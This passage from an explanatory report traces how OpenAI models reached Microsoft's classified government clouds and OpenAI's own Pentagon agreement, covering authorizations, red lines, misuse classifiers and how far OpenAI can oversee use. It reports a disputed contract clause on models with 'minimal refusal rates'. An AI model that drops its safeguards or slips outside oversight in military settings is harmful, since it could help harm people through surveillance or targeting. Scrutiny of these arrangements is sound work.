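Outsiders could not check how well the system worked. Microsoft published no error rates for intelligence tasks with its announcement, and the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not immediately answer questions from Bloomberg or Gizmodo. Some secrecy is unavoidable because a realistic test would use secret files. Officials with clearance can examine the system, but their authorization is mainly a judgement about security, and a secure service can still give bad answers. Contracts reveal much less than test results would, yet The Intercept had to sue to obtain the Pentagon's contract records on several AI companies, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

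## Authorizations, newer models and OpenAI's own Pentagon agreement (August 2024 to late 2026)

For its first eight months in the Top Secret cloud, GPT-4 was available only for testing. On 16 January 2025, Microsoft announced that Azure OpenAI Service had been authorized under ICD 503, the intelligence agencies' own scheme. DefenseScoop's *OpenAI’s GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use in Microsoft’s Azure* reported that agencies could now use the service for their most secret work. By then Microsoft was offering a newer model there, GPT-4o, which handles images and sound as well as text.

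### The authorizations

The service also needed approval in Microsoft's less secret government clouds. The table gives the dates for all three.

| Cloud | Authorization | Decision | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Government | FedRAMP High | By 12 August 2024 | 12 August 2024 |
| Azure Government | IL4 and IL5 | By 3 September 2024 | 3 September 2024 |
| Top Secret cloud | ICD 503 | By 16 January 2025 | 16 January 2025 |
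| Secret cloud | IL6 | Early February 2025 | 16 April 2025 |

The sources disagree about when Azure OpenAI received FedRAMP High approval. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI, including GPT-4o, Approved as a Service within the FedRAMP High* (Phillips, 2024) announced it on 12 August, but the company's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025) dates it to September. August must be right, since Microsoft could hardly have announced the approval before receiving it. The 2025 post probably grouped it with the IL4 and IL5 authorizations, which Microsoft added to the August post on 3 September.

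Oddly, the service was authorized for Top Secret data before Secret data. This was possible because DISA and the intelligence agencies decide independently. With DISA's approval, the service was authorized at every classification level, as Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* also reported.

All of these decisions are about protecting data. For FedRAMP, Phillips described documentation, testing and audits by independent assessors, followed by continuous monitoring. None of the decisions requires proof that the model summarizes a report correctly. An authorization also does not make a particular use lawful, so an official who has no right to search someone's messages still has no right to search them on an approved system.

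Microsoft tells government customers that security accreditation depends on how they configure and use the service, and it leaves them to operate their own access controls.

### Microsoft's promises and its known customers

With the Top Secret authorization, Microsoft promised that neither other customers nor OpenAI could see a customer's prompts, answers, embeddings or training data, and that nobody would use them to train other models or improve Microsoft's or anyone else's products. It also promised not to fine-tune a customer's model with this data unless the customer chose to.

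Microsoft's promise that OpenAI has no access is credible because the isolated cloud is not connected to OpenAI. Microsoft made no such promise about its own staff, who run the cloud. Some of them may need access to fix faults, and an agency would have to set limits on that access in its contract.

It is harder to establish who uses the service. Microsoft named Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and spy agencies, as an early adopter in both classified clouds. The two companies had announced their partnership in August 2024, before the Top Secret authorization, and *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) describes GPT-4 as central to it. Microsoft was also working with Scale AI on software that condenses large amounts of information into draft plans and orders for the Pentagon's Indo-Pacific and European commands.

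Microsoft did not name any intelligence agency as a user when it announced the authorizations or the newer models. Palantir's software may well give intelligence analysts access to OpenAI's models, but Palantir's adoption of the service is not evidence that a particular agency relies on it.

### How quickly new models arrived

Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability* (2026) promised frontier AI "at unprecedented speed". The dates support this for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only five weeks earlier, on 11 December 2025 (*Introducing GPT‑5.2*, 2025).

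| Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 goes live in the Top Secret cloud, 2 May 2024 | 415 |
| GPT-4 goes live in the Top Secret cloud, 2 May 2024 | Microsoft announces the ICD 503 authorization, 16 January 2025 | 259 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | Microsoft announces it in both classified clouds, 15 January 2026 | 35 |

These intervals cover different work, so they don't show that the process became twelve times faster. The 415 days include engineering that Microsoft had to do only once, such as getting the service to run without the internet. The 259 days were mostly government review, plus any gap between the decision and the announcement, which was about ten weeks for IL6. By January 2026 Microsoft was adding a model to a service that already ran in both clouds and had its authorizations. Microsoft did not say whether GPT-5.2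 needed a new authorization decision.

GPT-4o makes a somewhat better comparison. OpenAI released it on 13 May 2024, and Microsoft announced it for Top Secret work 248 days later, though Microsoft may have installed it earlier. The drop from 248 days to 35 is still large. Microsoft attributed it to customer requests for faster access. New hardware may also have helped, since Microsoft had announced Nvidia's H200 chips for both classified clouds on 4 December 2025, according to its *Azure Government* blog.

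The pace does not seem to have lasted. Microsoft (2026) announced GPT-5.6 for its commercial cloud on 9 July. Two months later, on 9 September, it made three GPT-5.6 models available to government customers, along with a service for building agents, which are programs that use approved tools to carry out multi-step tasks (*Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models*, 2026). That announcement covered Azure Government, which holds no classified data.

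GPT-5.2 is still the newest model that Microsoft has announced for its classified clouds. *Azure Government*, an independent guide to Microsoft's plans (Sanfilippo, 2024), listed it in August 2026, and by 28 November Microsoft's government blog had announced nothing newer for those clouds. Commercial customers received GPT-6.2 on 17 November (Microsoft, 2026). Unless Microsoft has installed a newer model without announcing it, analysts with Top Secret clearances are using one that is almost a year old.

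### OpenAI gets its own way in

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft used to restrict how it could serve US national security customers, because it had to sell its API through Azure. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced new terms that kept this exclusivity in general but let it serve these customers on any cloud. In April 2026, Microsoft dropped the restriction for all customers and products.

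OpenAI first used its new freedom for unclassified work. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a version of ChatGPT for the Pentagon's AI platform. Albergotti's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had insisted on "all lawful uses", and that OpenAI accepted this but kept the model's standard safeguards.

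The classified agreement followed on 27 February, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Biddle reported that Anthropic had refused to extend its own deal to classified networks unless the contract ruled out domestic spying and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that his company's deal was "definitely rushed".

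A day later, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) set out three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. OpenAI enforces these limits through the contract and several other safeguards. It runs the models only in a cloud, with its own safety stack, and can update the classifiers that check for misuse. It also sends engineers with security clearances to help the users, and keeps cleared safety researchers "in the loop".

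The contract lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", and its red lines are weaker than those in OpenAI's summary. The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control of a particular weapon, the restriction does not apply. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* included this condition when it listed the red lines, but OpenAI left it out of its own list.

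On surveillance, the first version barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as judged by existing law. This left a gap because agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added language that bars deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with purchased data. The added text still covers only deliberate monitoring, so it would probably not apply to information about Americans that an analyst comes across while lawfully watching a foreigner.

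OpenAI also said the Defense Department had assured it that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. The most prominent contract for OpenAI's models on classified networks therefore excludes some of the agencies that Microsoft built its Top Secret service for.

In March 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI would also sell to US agencies through Amazon, for classified and unclassified work (*OpenAI to sell AI to US agencies through Amazon cloud unit*). On 1 May, the Pentagon signed agreements for its classified networks with seven companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). The Decoder counted Oracle as an eighth (*Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*).

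### The two routes compared

An official with a classified document and a question for an OpenAI model may therefore have two ways to ask it.

| | Azure OpenAI in the Top Secret cloud | OpenAI's own agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | Microsoft, in its terms | OpenAI and the Pentagon, in their contract |
| Who sees prompts | The agency, and perhaps Microsoft's cleared staff | The Pentagon and OpenAI's classifiers, and perhaps OpenAI's cleared staff |
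| Who can stop misuse | The agency; Microsoft, through its filters | The Pentagon; OpenAI, through its safety stack or by ending the contract |
| Pentagon intelligence agencies | Can use it | Need a new agreement |

The main difference is how much OpenAI can know about the use of its model. Microsoft's service keeps agencies' use secret from OpenAI, so OpenAI cannot notice if someone uses the model to track dissidents. Under its own agreement, OpenAI has at least some chance of noticing. OpenAI says this setup lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines, but it has not explained how much of the traffic its staff can read or what happens when a classifier flags a secret operation.

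The assurance about the NSA covers only OpenAI's own services. Nothing OpenAI published bars the NSA from using Azure OpenAI, so the March amendment does not rule out NSA use of OpenAI's models.

The two routes also explain a confusing claim from early 2026, that Anthropic was the only AI company cleared for the military's classified systems. Albergotti wrote on 11 February that ChatGPT, unlike Claude, was not cleared for top secret use. This is literally consistent with the authorizations, because ChatGPT is OpenAI's own product and the government had authorized Microsoft's service, which provides the models behind ChatGPT for agencies to build on. The broader claim about companies is true only if one ignores Microsoft, since GPT-4o had been available for Top Secret work for more than a year and GPT-5.2 for almost a month.

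Claude had taken a fairly similar path. Reuters reported that Anthropic had worked with Palantir and Amazon to bring it to classified systems. Anthropic seems to have received credit for a model in another company's cloud, while OpenAI, which had no classified contract of its own, did not.

OpenAI encouraged the confusion when it explained in February that it had initially stayed out of classified contracts because it "did not feel that our safeguards and systems were ready". By then, its models had been in the Top Secret cloud for 22 months, without OpenAI's staff or safety stack. OpenAI may have considered Microsoft's safeguards sufficient, or regarded the matter as Microsoft's responsibility.

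### Doubts about the agreement

Much of the criticism concerns the word "lawful". The Decoder reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to similar wording because he thought current law left gaps. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The language it published only partly supports this, because it gives a date for one Pentagon directive, on autonomous weapons, but none for "applicable law" or "Department policy". Other parts of the contract, which OpenAI has not published, might resolve this.

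OpenAI's argument about cloud deployment is stronger, but limited. The company reasons that a fully autonomous drone needs a model on board, so a model that runs only in a data center cannot power one. That seems right for a drone that has lost its radio link, but it does not prevent people from using the model to choose targets, which requires no model on the weapon. According to Biddle, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude for "target identification" in Iran.

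The contract files that Biddle obtained also raise doubts about OpenAI's staff as a safeguard. Under the 27 February amendment, the company's engineers help government employees install and use the system, and the Pentagon can send them to "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands. Engineers whose job is to help a customer succeed are not well placed to police that customer. The cleared safety researchers might be, but the "System Oversight" section, which presumably bears on this, is entirely blacked out. The files released on Google and xAI contain no such section.

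Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, told Biddle that the labs' close involvement in Pentagon work casts doubt on the limits they claim to have set. Heidy Khlaaf, by then chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, saw a conflict of interest in asking AI companies to forecast the risks of their own products. Her point also applies to a safety stack that OpenAI both runs and judges. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans replied that the signed agreement contains the red lines and that the company's tools refuse uses that cross them.

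### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

Whether the tools refuse requests is in dispute. Language models decline some requests, and the public version of ChatGPT will not rank people for drone strikes. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports a clause in another of the released files on "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The clause was in version P00003 of the contract. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to that version.

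OpenAI denies this. Evans said the file was an early draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI rejected the language and that the company "has never agreed" to such a requirement. On the Pentagon's side, a government lawyer first confirmed that the file was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and eventually said the file was not the final version. The Intercept had asked for final documents only, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft.

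A Pentagon spokesperson then said that the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI. That would be true even if the clause had been in force for three weeks in February before the later agreement replaced it. Evans's denial, however, would be false if the clause was ever in force. The final text of P00003 would show whether it was, but neither side has released it. The 27 February contract has a section under the same heading, but its text is fully redacted.

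Khlaaf read the phrase as meaning "little or no safeguards", but it could also mean something milder. An analyst who needs a summary of a captured manual on nerve gas cannot use a model that refuses to discuss nerve gas, so a lower refusal rate for such requests would be reasonable. But it is unclear from the file which requests the Pentagon had in mind, and OpenAI has said that it supplies no models with their "guardrails off". If OpenAI did reject the clause, it evidently also thought the wording went too far.

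### OpenAI's current rules

OpenAI has since made its approach general policy. By October 2025 its usage policy prohibited use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". The current version, in force since 20 November 2026, extends that rule to law enforcement. OpenAI can grant approved partners exceptions to other prohibitions case by case. The policy still prohibits developing, buying or using weapons.

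OpenAI went from a ban on military use in 2023 to a rule in 2024 that no longer prohibited much of it, and then to a system of permissions. For a government customer, the published prohibitions now matter less than what OpenAI agrees to in private.

In its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI rules out mass domestic surveillance, force without appropriate human judgment, and uses that evade the law or oversight. OpenAI had avoided the question of targeting in January 2024, but it now says that uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", though they call for heightened scrutiny. It treats offensive operations the same way because it sees no workable line between offense and defense. In its view, human judgment does not require a person to approve each action of a system, provided that people have set the type of target, the area and the duration.

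In these principles, OpenAI also claims less ability to check how its models are used, accepting that its visibility in highly sensitive environments "may appropriately be limited". It wants government officials with the right access to oversee use, with audit logs and misuse classifiers where the risk is high. The principles do not bind agencies that use the same models through Azure.
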